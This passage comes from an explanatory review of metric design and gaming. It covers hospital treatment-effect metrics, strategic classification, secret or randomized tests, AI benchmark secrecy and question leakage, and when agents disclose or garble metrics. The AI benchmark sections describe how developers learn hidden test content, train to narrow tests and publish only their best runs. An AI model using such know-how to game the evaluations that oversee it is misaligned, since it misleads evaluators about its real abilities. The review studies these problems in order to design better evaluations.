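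Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation based on 7,264 patients from a trial of stroke drugs. The outcome was a score from −4 to 3 that combined death, recovery and side effects. When the regulator rewarded the total effect without using any patient characteristics, regret was 0.074 per patient. Using age and sex raised it to 0.089. Regret fell substantially once the regulator used the most informative characteristics, and fewer than half of all the characteristics were enough.

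The average treated outcome had a regret of only 0.025 in the same simulation. The drug combination helped fewer than one in five patients, and the average treated outcome led the hospital to treat almost nobody, which did no harm. The total effect with a crude baseline led it to treat about half the patients. The horse data reversed the ranking, with a regret of 0.048 for the total effect with a crude baseline and 0.148 for the average treated outcome. A regulator with poor data therefore can't assume that a counterfactual metric is an improvement, especially if treatment often harms people.

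### Where an untreated baseline can come from

To reward the total effect of the hospital's treatment, the regulator needs to know only what would happen to patients without the treatment, not how well it works. The regulator can therefore use the untreated group from a clinical trial, even if the trial tested a different treatment.

Other records can also supply the baseline if untreated patients had the same prospects as treated patients with the same recorded characteristics. In either case, the outside data must include every type of patient the hospital sees, and untreated outcomes must depend on patients' characteristics in the same way in the data as at the hospital. A trial that excluded people over 80 can't supply a baseline for them, and an old trial may give the wrong baseline if ordinary care has since improved.

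The hospital's own untreated patients are a more convenient source for the baseline, but the hospital decides who they are. In the earlier example of 300 patients whom the regulator can't tell apart, the hospital could operate on the healthiest and middle groups. The regulator would then see only the sickest patients go untreated, and 40% of them survive. Using that rate as the baseline, it would credit the hospital with saving 58 lives in the healthiest group and 57 in the middle one, a total of 115, when the operations had saved only one.

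Even without hidden information, this method requires some untreated patients of every type. A hospital that follows the best policy will treat everyone who benefits, which leaves no untreated patients of those types for comparison. The regulator could require the hospital to leave some of these patients untreated at random, but that may be unethical if the treatment is known to work. A policy that applies everywhere at once, like England's four-hour limit, has no comparison group either.

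The model also assumes that treating one person doesn't affect another. A vaccination clinic protects people who never visit it, so comparing its patients with their unvaccinated neighbours would understate what it achieves. The problem is harder with a dominant online platform, because it influences businesses and customers who don't use it, and there may be no similar market without the platform to use as a comparison.

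### Ranking hospitals with different patients

Patients and insurers often want to compare hospitals, but the total treatment effect is a poor guide. A large hospital can save more lives than a small one simply because it has more patients. Even hospitals of the same size can have different totals because they treat different mixes of patients.

Suppose a second hospital has better surgeons, so that survival after surgery is one percentage point higher in every group. It also has 300 patients, but 80 are in the healthiest group, 200 in the middle group and only 20 in the sickest. It can save about 12 lives (3% of 200 plus 31% of 20), while the first hospital saves 32, so a ranking by total effect would put the hospital with better surgeons second.

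Wang and colleagues solve this by weighting each hospital's patients to match the same reference population. If the reference population has 100 patients in each group, each of the second hospital's sickest patients counts five times and each patient in its middle group counts half. Its score becomes 34, against 32 for the first hospital. The weights don't affect whether an operation raises or lowers the score, so a hospital with enough capacity still treats everyone who would benefit.

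But a hospital without enough capacity might change its priorities. Suppose its surgeons match the first hospital's, but it has only five patients in the middle group and 250 in the sickest. Each patient in the middle group then counts 20 times, and each of the sickest counts 0.4 times. An operation in the middle group adds an expected 0.4 to the score (20 × 2%), while one in the sickest group adds only 0.12, although it is 15 times as likely to save a life. If time is short, the hospital scores best by operating on the middle group first.

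Weighting also magnifies the effect of chance. The number of the second hospital's 20 sickest patients who survive surgery would typically vary by about two from chance alone. Because each counts five times, the score would vary by about ten, far more than the two-point difference between the hospitals. A hospital that fears a bad ranking would again have a reason to avoid its sickest patients, as Dranove and colleagues warned.

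### Rewarding improvement rather than gaming

So far the hospital has chosen its patients but hasn't changed their recorded characteristics. Students, job applicants and businesses can often change the features an evaluator judges them on. The evaluator then wants to reward the changes that make them better at what it cares about.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, give the example of a student who can study, cheat on a test or copy homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points each to the test and homework marks, an hour of cheating adds three to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework mark only. If the teacher grades only the test, cheating raises the grade most per hour. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds two points to the final grade, while an hour of cheating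 or copying adds only 1.5.

Studying therefore becomes the best choice, although it isn't the fastest way to raise either mark. This holds whenever the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade. A review site could likewise rank restaurants on both their reviews and their number of visitors, since better food improves both, even though an owner can fake either one.

No choice of weights helps if gaming is too easy. If an hour of studying added only one point to each mark, the student could get the same marks from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, and have 20 minutes left over. No rule that rewards higher marks could then persuade her to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle in their model. They also prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum of the marks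 can too.

Their teacher has to know how much each activity raises each mark, and which activities count as learning. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, explain why such knowledge can be hard to get. Suppose an employer notices that skilled programmers contribute more to open-source software. Contributing may build skill, or skilled people may be more likely to contribute. The employer's data could look the same in both cases, but rewarding contributions would produce better programmers only in the first.

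They define the improvement a decision rule produces as the average true outcome, Y, after people respond to the rule, minus the average before. A rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive, and gaming otherwise. The hospital metrics use the same kind of comparison, with surgery in place of exposure to the rule. But the definition averages over people, so when Y is programming skill, a rule can count as encouraging improvement even if one applicant learns to program and nine pad their CVs.

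An evaluator can't solve this problem just by using features that cause the outcome and ignoring the rest, because rewarding other features can also produce improvement. A test mark doesn't cause knowledge, but rewarding high marks can still lead to learning if studying is the easiest way to get them. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a rule uses only a non-causal feature and still produces improvement, because people find it easier to change the feature together with its underlying cause than to change it alone.

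Their main result is that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must already be able to tell cause from effect. To prove it, they suppose there is a procedure that always finds such a rule if one exists. Take two variables known to be directly linked, such as contributions and skill, and suppose people can change only their contributions. If the procedure finds a rule that raises skill, contributions must cause skill. If it finds none, skill must cause contributions. Repeating this for every linked pair would reveal the direction of every causal link, which observational data alone generally can't do. The proof also relies on the assumption that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the first would improve the second.

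Good incentives are still possible despite this result, because an evaluator can learn about causes by experiment. The employer could give weight to open-source contributions in some hiring rounds but not others, and later test whether applicants' skills improved. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes two similar methods. One uses people's responses to a series of rules, and the other treats differences between published rules as a natural experiment. Both apply to predictions of a quantity, not to yes-or-no decisions such as whether to hire someone.

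*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) shows that finding a suitable rule can be computationally difficult, even for an evaluator who knows the causes. It also considers people who don't fully know the rule or what causes what. An applicant who wrongly believes that certificates build skill may waste effort on them even when the employer has chosen its rule well.

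## Does it help to keep the test secret or random?

An evaluator can make a metric harder to game by hiding what the metric will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, trace this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that people preparing for civil service tests would study all of the syllabus if they couldn't tell which parts the examiners would choose. In 2004, Bevan and Hood suggested assessing NHS organisations less predictably for the same reason.

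### Hiding what each task is worth

Suppose the call centre needs its operators to close calls and to write notes for colleagues, and can now measure both, though with some error. Each operator finds one task easier, but only she knows which. A unit of effort on the harder task is 1.25 times as burdensome to her as a unit on the easier one.

If the company publishes the same rate for both tasks, she works only on the easier one. Paying 1.25 times as much for the harder task would make her willing to do both, but the company doesn't know which task that is. Letting her choose between two pay plans, one favouring calls and the other notes, wouldn't solve this, because an operator who finds notes easy would choose the plan meant for those who find them hard, and then write only notes. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear pay plans gets both kinds of operator to work on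 both tasks.

The company could instead announce that it will toss a coin once the work is done, and pay a bonus only for calls or only for notes. An operator who has neglected one task then risks getting almost no bonus. If she dislikes risk, she can protect herself by doing some of each. With a bonus rate β, risk aversion r and a cost ratio λ (here 1.25), the gap between her efforts on the two tasks is ln(λ)/(rβ), as long as she works on both. These rules all lead to the same total cost of effort:

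| Pay rule | Operator's risk aversion | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rate of 0.44 for each task | any | 0.44 | 0 |
| Coin toss, rate of 1 for the chosen task | 2 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Coin toss, rate of 1 for the chosen task | 8 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

The company has to pay for this balance, because a risk-averse operator wants compensation for uncertain earnings. The coin toss adds little to that compensation once she has hedged against it. Measurement error adds more, because her bonus now depends on one noisy measurement at a rate of 1 instead of two at a rate of 0.44 each. If the errors on the two tasks are independent, compensating her for them costs about 2.5 times as much.

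Hiding the weights works best when operators only slightly prefer one task, strongly dislike risk and have their work measured accurately. As these conditions become more extreme, the company does almost as well as if it knew which task each operator preferred. A published rule is better if the company already knows each operator's preference, if operators find both tasks equally easy, or if the company cares too little about balance between the tasks to justify the extra pay. It is also better if operators hardly mind risk, because they then ignore the coin toss and do only the easier task.

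These comparisons cover only pay rules that are linear once the coin has been flipped. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published rule could in theory give the same incentives for less money. They still argue for randomizing because they think such a rule would be hard to describe and understand.

### Hiding which tasks the evaluator can test

A large AI developer may not mind the risk of a single unlucky test. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that secrecy can still lead such a developer to spread its effort over more tasks if it is unsure what the evaluator knows. The paper starts from the set F of all tasks that matter to society. Each task f has a social relevance μ(f), such as how often people need it, and an AI model's value to society is its average score on all the tasks, weighted by μ.

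Neither side knows every task. The evaluator's awareness set, F_E, contains the tasks it knows exist, and F_M is the same set for the developer. The sets may overlap, and some tasks may be in neither. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then chooses what model to build, and the evaluator runs the test.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed test, the developer gains nothing from doing well on tasks outside it. Truong and colleagues prove that such a test therefore can't guarantee the best result for society. For any published test that omits some tasks, they can construct a case in which an omitted task matters a great deal and a different model would have been much better at it. The result may still be good, for example if the omitted tasks require the same skills that the test rewards.

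Drawing tasks at random from a *published* list would not solve this problem. The developer's expected score would be its average over the list, so it would train just as if the evaluator were going to test every task on it. The list also has to be secret. A developer that expects one randomly drawn task then trains for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks the evaluator is to have it.

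Suppose people use a chatbot equally often in English, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, but the evaluator has tests only in English and Spanish. The developer's capacity is limited, so that the squares of its model's four skill levels add up to at most 1. If each score equals the skill level in that language, the outcomes are these:

| What the developer believes | Score in English and Spanish | Score in Hindi and Swahili | Average over all four |
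|---|---|---|---|
| The test covers only English and Spanish | 0.71 | 0 | 0.35 |
| English and Spanish have a 40% chance each, Hindi and Swahili 10% each | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All four are equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The developer in this example is risk-neutral, and spreads its effort across languages only because skill in each one gets harder to improve as it rises. If the developer could trade skill in one language for skill in another at a constant rate, it would put all its effort into the language it thought most likely to be tested. Operators in the call-centre example trade effort between tasks at a constant rate, so the coin toss works only on those who dislike risk.

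Truong and colleagues show that society's loss is at most 4B × TV(μ, π), where π is the developer's belief about which task the evaluator will draw. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on the same task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the table's middle row, 15 percentage points must move from English and 15 from Spanish to the other two languages, so TV is 0.3.

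With B equal to 1, the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because no score can exceed 1. The actual loss is 0.07. A slightly more careful version of the same proof gives 2B × TV, or 0.6 here, which is still very loose. The theorem is less useful for predicting the size of the loss than for showing that it depends on how closely the developer's belief matches society's needs.

### Why the developer's belief matters

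In the last row of the table, the developer mistakenly thinks the evaluator may be able to test all four languages. The evaluator can test only English and Spanish, and a developer that knew this would drop the other two and raise its expected score from 0.50 to 0.71. Secrecy helps only while the developer thinks the evaluator may know about more tasks than it does.

Truong and colleagues argue that developers have recently been well informed about new capabilities, and mention OpenAI's investment in benchmarks such as FrontierMath. But a developer can know about many tasks and still doubt that the evaluator knows about them too. A developer that has dealt with a small, underfunded regulator for years may have a fairly accurate idea of what it doesn't test. Keeping the list of tasks secret won't by itself convince that developer that the list is long.

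Secrecy also can't get a developer to work on a task it has never thought of. Even on tasks it knows about, the developer may lack the data to measure its progress. Truong and colleagues therefore consider a developer that has only a sample of tasks to train on, and show that its worst-case error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size.

The measure of social value is an average, so it may be a poor guide for safety. If the task weights μ reflect only how often people ask for something, a model could help with a rare but catastrophic request and its average would barely fall. The evaluator would have to weight tasks by the harm at stake as well as by their frequency.

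### How repeated testing gives the secret away

A score based on one task is very noisy, so an evaluator will usually want to use several. If k tasks are drawn from a much larger pool and individual task scores have variance σ², the average score has variance of about σ²/k. But in the repeated version of the model, the developer sees each round's tasks after the round, so it also learns more about what the evaluator tests when k is larger.

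Truong and colleagues assume that the developer starts with a belief that matches society's needs and gives that belief as much weight as |F| observed tasks, where |F| is the total number of tasks. After t rounds of k tasks each, the developer has seen kt tasks, which account for kt/(kt + |F|) of its belief. With 400 tasks in total and ten per round, this share is 20% after ten rounds and 50% after forty. The bound on society's loss is 4B times the share, so it rises as the developer learns more of the secret.

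New questions don't necessarily stop this kind of leakage. The benchmark LiveBench changes its tasks every month, which makes old answers in the training data less useful. But if a benchmark's new questions keep testing the same skills, developers can still learn which skills to train.

The evaluator can respond by changing what it tests. In the model, the evaluator finds one gap in its coverage each round, and is more likely to find larger gaps. It then shifts a share ρ of the test's weight towards tasks near that gap. If ρ is 0.1, the part of the bound that comes from the original mismatch falls to 35% of its starting value after ten rounds and 12% after twenty.

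Some mismatch can remain because the evaluator's corrections are imprecise. Truong and colleagues write that this mismatch vanishes as corrections become rarer, but the bound they prove in the appendix doesn't depend on ρ. The claim that correction restores good incentives in the long run is therefore only approximately true.

An evaluator might discover gaps in its test through incident reports, audits of its coverage, or checks on whether models' rankings change with different tasks. Truong and colleagues derive their correction rule from a simple model in which users encounter all tasks equally often and are more likely to complain about worse failures. These assumptions are optimistic for harms that users don't notice. Someone who gets a plausible but wrong answer about a medicine may never complain, which would leave the gap in the test open.

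### How many tasks to use

To choose k, Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to their bound on long-run exploitation (leaving out the constant 4B):

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k)

The first term falls as k rises, while the second rises because developers learn more from each round. Old observations also become less useful as the evaluator changes the test, so a higher ρ makes the second term smaller. If ρ|F| is greater than σ², the loss is lowest at

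k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

For σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and |F| = 400, ρ|F| is 40 and k* is 20/(6.32 − 0.5), or about 3.4 tasks a round. Nearby values of k do about as well:

| Tasks per round | Variance of the score | Exploitation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.091 | 0.153 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 |
| 40 | 0.006 | 0.500 | 0.506 |

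If the evaluator corrected gaps twice as fast, at ρ = 0.2, the best number of tasks would rise to about 4.7. If it hardly corrected them, so that ρ|F| was no more than σ², it should use as many tasks as it can, because developers would learn the test anyway and more tasks would at least make the scores more accurate.

A score based on four pass-or-fail questions would be useless for most purposes, because a model that could pass half of all the questions would often score 25% or 75%. But a "task" here can also be a whole dataset, which would make scores less noisy and σ smaller. The formula also gives a unit of variance the same weight as a unit of exploitation. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release might weigh them differently.

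### A semisynthetic test

Truong and colleagues tested their results in a semisynthetic simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They estimated eight underlying skills, and how much each question depends on them, from 48 AI models' real answers to 13,542 questions. They simulated everything else, including the developer, the evaluator and the rounds of testing. The evaluator knew only four of the eight skills, which covered 90 of the 400 tasks in the pool.

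In a single round with a secret, random test, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible result for society. With a fixed public test, the result stayed well short of that, no matter how many of its known tasks the evaluator published. Secrecy helped more when the developer knew about more skills.

Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss grew steadily, and faster when the evaluator used more tasks. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. Total loss ranged from under 0.1 to about 8 across the combinations of k and ρ, and was highest when the evaluator used many tasks and rarely updated them. Truong and colleagues point out that many real benchmarks work like this. Stanford's HELM, for example, added about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds every year.

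The formula for k* did less well in the simulation. With ρ = 0.1 it recommended 11.5 tasks, but the loss was lowest at 34. With ρ = 0.01 it recommended 9.7, but the loss was lowest at 3. Truong and colleagues say that the loss at ρ = 0.1 hardly changes over a wide range of k. But with faster correction, the best number of tasks rose more than tenfold, while the formula's recommendation rose by less than a fifth. Both comparisons also used σ = √2, which is a larger spread than scores between 0 and 1 can have. The formula is therefore better evidence about which quantities matter than about how many tasks to use.

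The simulation can't show whether real developers hold the beliefs that make secrecy work, because the researchers chose those beliefs. It also gives the developer a fixed capacity, so improving one skill always weakens another. If better training improves many skills at once, a narrow public test does less harm and secrecy helps less.

### When the secret test measures something else

Dave and colleagues' simulation of six competing developers also compares public and private benchmarks, with results less favourable to secrecy. They measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to what that benchmark measures. In runs where language models played the developers, regulator and funders, making all 13 benchmarks private narrowed this gap on ten but widened it on the other three (Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning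 and Legal Reasoning).

Dave and colleagues modelled a private benchmark as one that weights abilities somewhat differently from the public version. Suppose a medical benchmark is supposed to give 65% of its weight to knowledge and 35% to reasoning, and a model scores 60 on knowledge and 80 on reasoning. Its overall score should be 67. If the private questions depend equally on both, the score rises to 70, although the model is no better for doctors. The simulated developers had invested heavily in reasoning because the benchmarks as a whole rewarded it, so a private medical test that gave reasoning too much weight scored them too highly.

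When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only how the benchmarks reported results, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. In the runs with simple rule-based developers, where they could separate the effect of the new weights on scores from any change in the developers' investments, the effect on scores accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gap.

This simulation therefore doesn't test whether secrecy makes developers train more broadly, and doesn't contradict *Strategic Evaluation*. It does identify another condition for secrecy to help, which is that the hidden questions must measure what the evaluator says they measure. Outsiders will find this hard to check if they can't see the questions. The simulation doesn't show whether any real private benchmark has drifted in this way, and Dave and colleagues describe it as a way to generate hypotheses. Even which benchmarks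 are affected depends on their assumptions. When the simulation began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge, the gaps for Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs.

### Who can check a secret test?

With a public benchmark, anyone can look for wrong answers or biased questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that a private benchmark leaves this checking to its curator, who alone controls access, updates and scoring. If the curator chose mainly questions that model A can answer and model B can't, A would look better, and outsiders couldn't find out why. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that closed tests make it harder for researchers to learn from a change in scores. Closed tests also don't stop developers from testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result, as some did on Chatbot Arena.

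The curator may have its own reasons to favour certain developers. Scale AI, which runs the private SEAL leaderboards, also sells training data to AI developers. Its customers could gain an advantage without seeing any test questions, because the training data they buy may resemble the tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the incentive to influence a benchmark's design grows with the stakes attached to its scores. Private benchmarks may therefore be hardest to trust when the stakes are high, which is also when evaluators most want them.

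Developers may also have unequal access to the secret. An evaluator that tests a proprietary model over the internet usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record all of them. After many evaluations, a developer may therefore know much more about the test than a newcomer does. Agreements not to keep records reduce this risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to follow them.

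*Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes that the developer send its model and the evaluator send its questions, both encrypted, to a protected area of a computer's hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other. This would slow the leakage of questions, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who doubts that the questions are good.

Secrecy can also be unfair to those being judged. Manheim notes that secrecy can undermine trust in a metric and that the law may require transparency. Newcomers can't easily learn what an evaluator wants when the rules are hidden, while well-connected agents can compare results and work out some of the rules. In the Kenyan experiment, participants' confusion about the secret rule protected the app's predictions, but the same confusion would be a failure for a school that wants its pupils to learn.

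Other research has found that a secret rule can lead to less accurate decisions than a public one when the evaluator doesn't know what people believe about the rule and so can't predict how they will respond.

### Public design with private questions

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's *content* private, including the questions, answers and scoring rules. The benchmark's *design*, meaning what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so, would be public.

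The College Board, which runs the SAT college admissions test in the US, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST has long tested face recognition software in a similar way, using images that the vendors never see and publishing detailed results, including any differences in accuracy between demographic groups. NIST doesn't sell face recognition software, so it has less reason than a commercial evaluator to favour a vendor.

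Publishing validity studies would help outsiders detect the kind of drift that Dave and colleagues simulated. If a private medical benchmark measured general reasoning instead of medical skill, its scores would predict performance on reasoning tests better than performance in clinics. An independent auditor could also inspect the questions without publishing them. Outsiders would have to trust the auditor, but they would no longer depend entirely on the curator.

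Some of this openness conflicts with the argument for secrecy in *Strategic Evaluation*. Private questions stop developers from memorizing answers, but developers can still learn from a public design which skills to train. If the evaluator in the chatbot example announced that its test covered English and Spanish, the developer would drop Hindi and Swahili without seeing a question. A description broad enough to leave developers guessing, such as "any language the product supports", would preserve more of the incentive to work on every language. But it would give outsiders less to check, and an evaluator with tests in only two languages would mislead them about what it can measure.

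An evaluator could reduce this conflict by publishing its questions and coverage after retiring them. Outsiders could then check past results, but developers would also learn from the published material, so the evaluator would have to keep finding new things to test. It may need help from the developers to do this, since they often know more about what their models can do.

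## When will an agent reveal a better way to measure it?

An evaluator who doesn't know what to measure might learn it from the agent, who usually knows the work better than anyone. According to a classic argument in economics, agents will volunteer whatever they can prove, because the evaluator will otherwise assume the worst. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) traces this line of work to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981.

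### Why silence should count as bad news

Suppose an inspector rates the hygiene of every restaurant in a town as low, medium or high, and a third of them get each rating. Diners would pay £10 for a meal if they knew the rating was low, £20 if it was medium and £30 if it was high. A restaurant can post its rating or keep it private, but it can't post a false one.

If no restaurant posts its rating, diners pay the average, £20. A high-rated restaurant can then earn £10 more by posting. Once all the high-rated restaurants post, diners know that a silent restaurant is either low or medium, and they pay it only £15. Medium-rated restaurants can then get £20 by posting, so they post too. Only the low-rated ones stay silent, and diners pay them £10, just as if they had posted. Economists call this process unravelling, and through it the evaluator learns every rating without needing the power to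 demand it.

### Where the argument breaks down

Disclosure may be costly, but *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost rules out unravelling only if paying it would leave some agents worse off than if the evaluator believed the worst about them. In the example, the cost has to exceed £10. A medium-rated restaurant that spent £12 to prove its rating would keep £8 of its £20, less than the £10 a low-rated restaurant gets for saying nothing.

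With a cost of £3, every restaurant above the lowest rating still posts. With a cost of £6, there are two possible outcomes. If diners assume that every silent restaurant is low-rated, a medium-rated one posts and keeps £14 instead of £10. But if diners expect medium-rated restaurants to stay silent too, they pay silent restaurants £15, so the medium-rated ones have no reason to post.

An evaluator may also be unsure whether the agent has any evidence to disclose. Ronald Dye found in 1985 that unravelling fails if agents can't prove they lack evidence, and *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes later models with the same result. Suppose the inspector has visited only half the restaurants. There are now three uninspected restaurants for every low-rated one, and the uninspected ones are worth £20 on average, so diners pay £17.50 at a restaurant with no posted rating.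 Low-rated restaurants gain £7.50 each by not posting their ratings, while uninspected ones lose £2.50 each.

This kind of doubt can delay disclosure as well as prevent it. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) models a firm whose investors don't know whether or when it has learned something. The firm may withhold what it knows until bad news about the market prompts it to disclose. A natural explanation is that bad news lowers the price investors will pay for a silent firm, so even mediocre information becomes worth releasing.

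Unravelling also requires the evaluator to draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback. Diners get feedback with every meal, but a regulator may not find out for years, or ever, what a firm left out.

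Agents also may not know what counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) considers firms that are unsure what their audience prefers. For instance, a restaurant that advertises its foie gras will attract some diners and repel others.

The argument fails in a more basic way if the evaluator doesn't know there is anything to disclose. If diners have never heard of hygiene ratings, they see nothing suspicious in a restaurant that doesn't post one and keep paying £20. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) analyses a restaurateur and a customer in this position. The customer can't reason that a better restaurateur would have disclosed the rating, so a restaurateur with a below-average rating does best to stay silent. A high-rated restaurant still gains by posting its rating, but this also teaches diners that ratings exist, and they may begin to suspect other restaurants that don't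 post theirs.

Agents may also keep quiet about other agents. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) studies an evaluator who offers contracts without knowing every type of agent. Some agents who could point out a type the evaluator doesn't know about are better off not doing so, because the evaluator might then redesign the contracts and buy less from them.

### Revealing a metric the evaluator has never heard of

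The restaurants want to look as good as possible. An agent whose pay depends on how hard its work seems has more mixed interests. If it shows that some tasks are hard, the evaluator may pay more for those, but it will also realise that the other tasks are easy. Wang and colleagues analyse this choice in a model with three steps:

1. The agent decides whether to reveal a metric X, before it knows what value X will have for the task.
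2. The evaluator sets the pay. If it doesn't know about X, it offers a single price p. If it does, it can offer a different price ρ(x) for each value x.
3. The agent learns its cost C and does the task if the price covers it. If it has revealed X, the evaluator verifies the value and pays the matching price.

With a single price p, an evaluator who values the task at b expects to gain F(p) × (b − p), as in the example of the contractor and his old complaints. If the evaluator knows about X, it chooses the best price ρ(x) for each value x, using the distribution of costs F_x for that value. Its expected gain is then the average of F_x(ρ(x)) × (b − ρ(x)) over the values of X.

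Suppose costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and a task is worth 1.5 to the evaluator. A single price of p gets a share p of the tasks done, so the evaluator maximises p(1.5 − p) and offers 0.75. Compare this with what happens if the agent reveals a metric that shows only whether its cost is above a certain threshold:

| What the evaluator can see | Price if easy | Price if hard | Tasks done | Agent's surplus | Evaluator's gain |
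|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.281 | 0.5625 |
| Whether the cost exceeds 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.7100 |
| Whether the cost exceeds 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 85% | 0.231 | 0.6825 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the agent gets 0.05 less for each easy task, so it loses 0.035 on average. But it can now accept all of the hard tasks, most of which it used to refuse, and so gains about 0.044. With a threshold of 0.2, the price of the easiest fifth of tasks falls from 0.75 to 0.20. The agent loses 0.11 on these and gains only 0.06 on the others.

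The agent should therefore reveal the first metric and conceal the second. Wang and colleagues give the example of a university that wants more money from the government. It would like to report how many low-income students it admits, because they cost more to support, but not how much it expects in private donations, because that would show it could manage without the money.

### The two theorems

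Let f be the density of the agent's costs. Both theorems assume that F is concave above the single price p*, so each further price rise of the same size adds no more tasks than the last. They also assume that F(c)/f(c) strictly increases with the cost c.

The first theorem concerns metrics that single out the hardest tasks. Suppose costs have a maximum C̄ with f(C̄) > 0, and the value of the task lies between C̄ and C̄ + 1/f(C̄). Then, for any threshold above some level, the agent gains by revealing whether its cost exceeds that threshold. In the example, the task must be worth between 1 and 2. If it were worth only 0.8, the evaluator would never pay for a task that costs more than 0.8, so the agent would gain nothing by identifying such tasks. If it were worth 2 or more, the evaluator would already be paying the maximum price of 1 for every task, and information could only lower some prices.

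The proof uses thresholds so high that the evaluator doesn't cut the price of easy tasks. With a threshold of 0.8, easy tasks still earn 0.75, hard ones earn 1, and the agent's surplus rises to 0.301. For a task worth 1.5, the proof covers every threshold above 0.75. The agent also gains at lower thresholds, down to about 0.68, because its surplus can rise despite a small cut in the price of easy tasks.

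The second theorem concerns metrics that single out the easiest tasks. It adds two conditions: costs near zero must be possible (f(0) > 0), and a 1% change in price from p* must change the number of tasks done by at least 1%. Under these conditions, the agent loses by revealing any metric with a threshold close enough to zero. The theorem gives no explicit cutoff, but in the example the agent is worse off at every threshold up to about 0.68.

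A threshold metric leaves part of the agent's cost hidden, and the agent's surplus comes from that part. If a metric revealed the exact cost, as the old billing system did for the contractor, the evaluator would pay exactly that amount and the agent would keep no surplus.

Learning about a metric never hurts the evaluator, which can always ignore it, so both sides gain when the agent chooses to reveal one. Forcing the agent to reveal a metric, however, can reduce their combined surplus. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, each task is worth 1. Costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for half the tasks and between 0.5 and 1.5 for the other half. When the evaluator learns which half each task belongs to, it buys the same number of tasks as before but more of the expensive ones, so the combined surplus falls from 0.242 to 0.234.

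### Why noise can help both sides

The agent may have a third option, which is to reveal the metric with noise added. Wang and colleagues call this garbling. With probability ε, the evaluator sees the true value of the metric. Otherwise it sees a random value, drawn so that "easy" and "hard" come up as often as they do in reality.

Consider a metric that shows whether the cost is above 0.65. In the example with evenly spread costs and a task worth 1.5, the agent would rather conceal this metric than reveal it fully. But it does better still with a noisy version in which ε is 0.6:

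| How the agent treats the metric | Price if labelled easy | Price if labelled hard | Tasks done | Agent's surplus | Evaluator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceals it | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.281 | 0.563 |
| Garbles it | 0.65 | 1.00 | 91% | 0.288 | 0.650 |
| Reveals it fully | 0.65 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.273 | 0.728 |

About 9% of all tasks are easy but labeled "hard", and the agent earns 0.35 more on each of them than it would under full disclosure. Another 9% are hard but labeled "easy". The agent refuses these and forgoes only 0.175 on each, so it gains more from the noise than it loses. The evaluator also prefers this to concealment, because the agent now does most of the hard tasks.

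Wang and colleagues find the same pattern when costs follow exponential distributions, which have many low values and a long tail of high ones. In some cases, an agent shares a metric that it would have concealed if it couldn't garble it. In others, the agent would have revealed the metric anyway but prefers to add noise. This can happen even though the agent places no value on privacy for its own sake.

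Garbling relies on the evaluator's commitment to keep the noise. Once the evaluator knows that the metric exists, it could measure the metric directly and raise its gain from 0.650 to 0.728. Wang and colleagues suggest that a platform might agree to keep the noise because agents would otherwise conceal the metric. But the platform already knows about the metric by the time it has to keep this promise. If it breaks the promise, it risks losing the agents' willingness to reveal the next metric, which matters little to an evaluator that deals with them only once.

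### Rides in Boston

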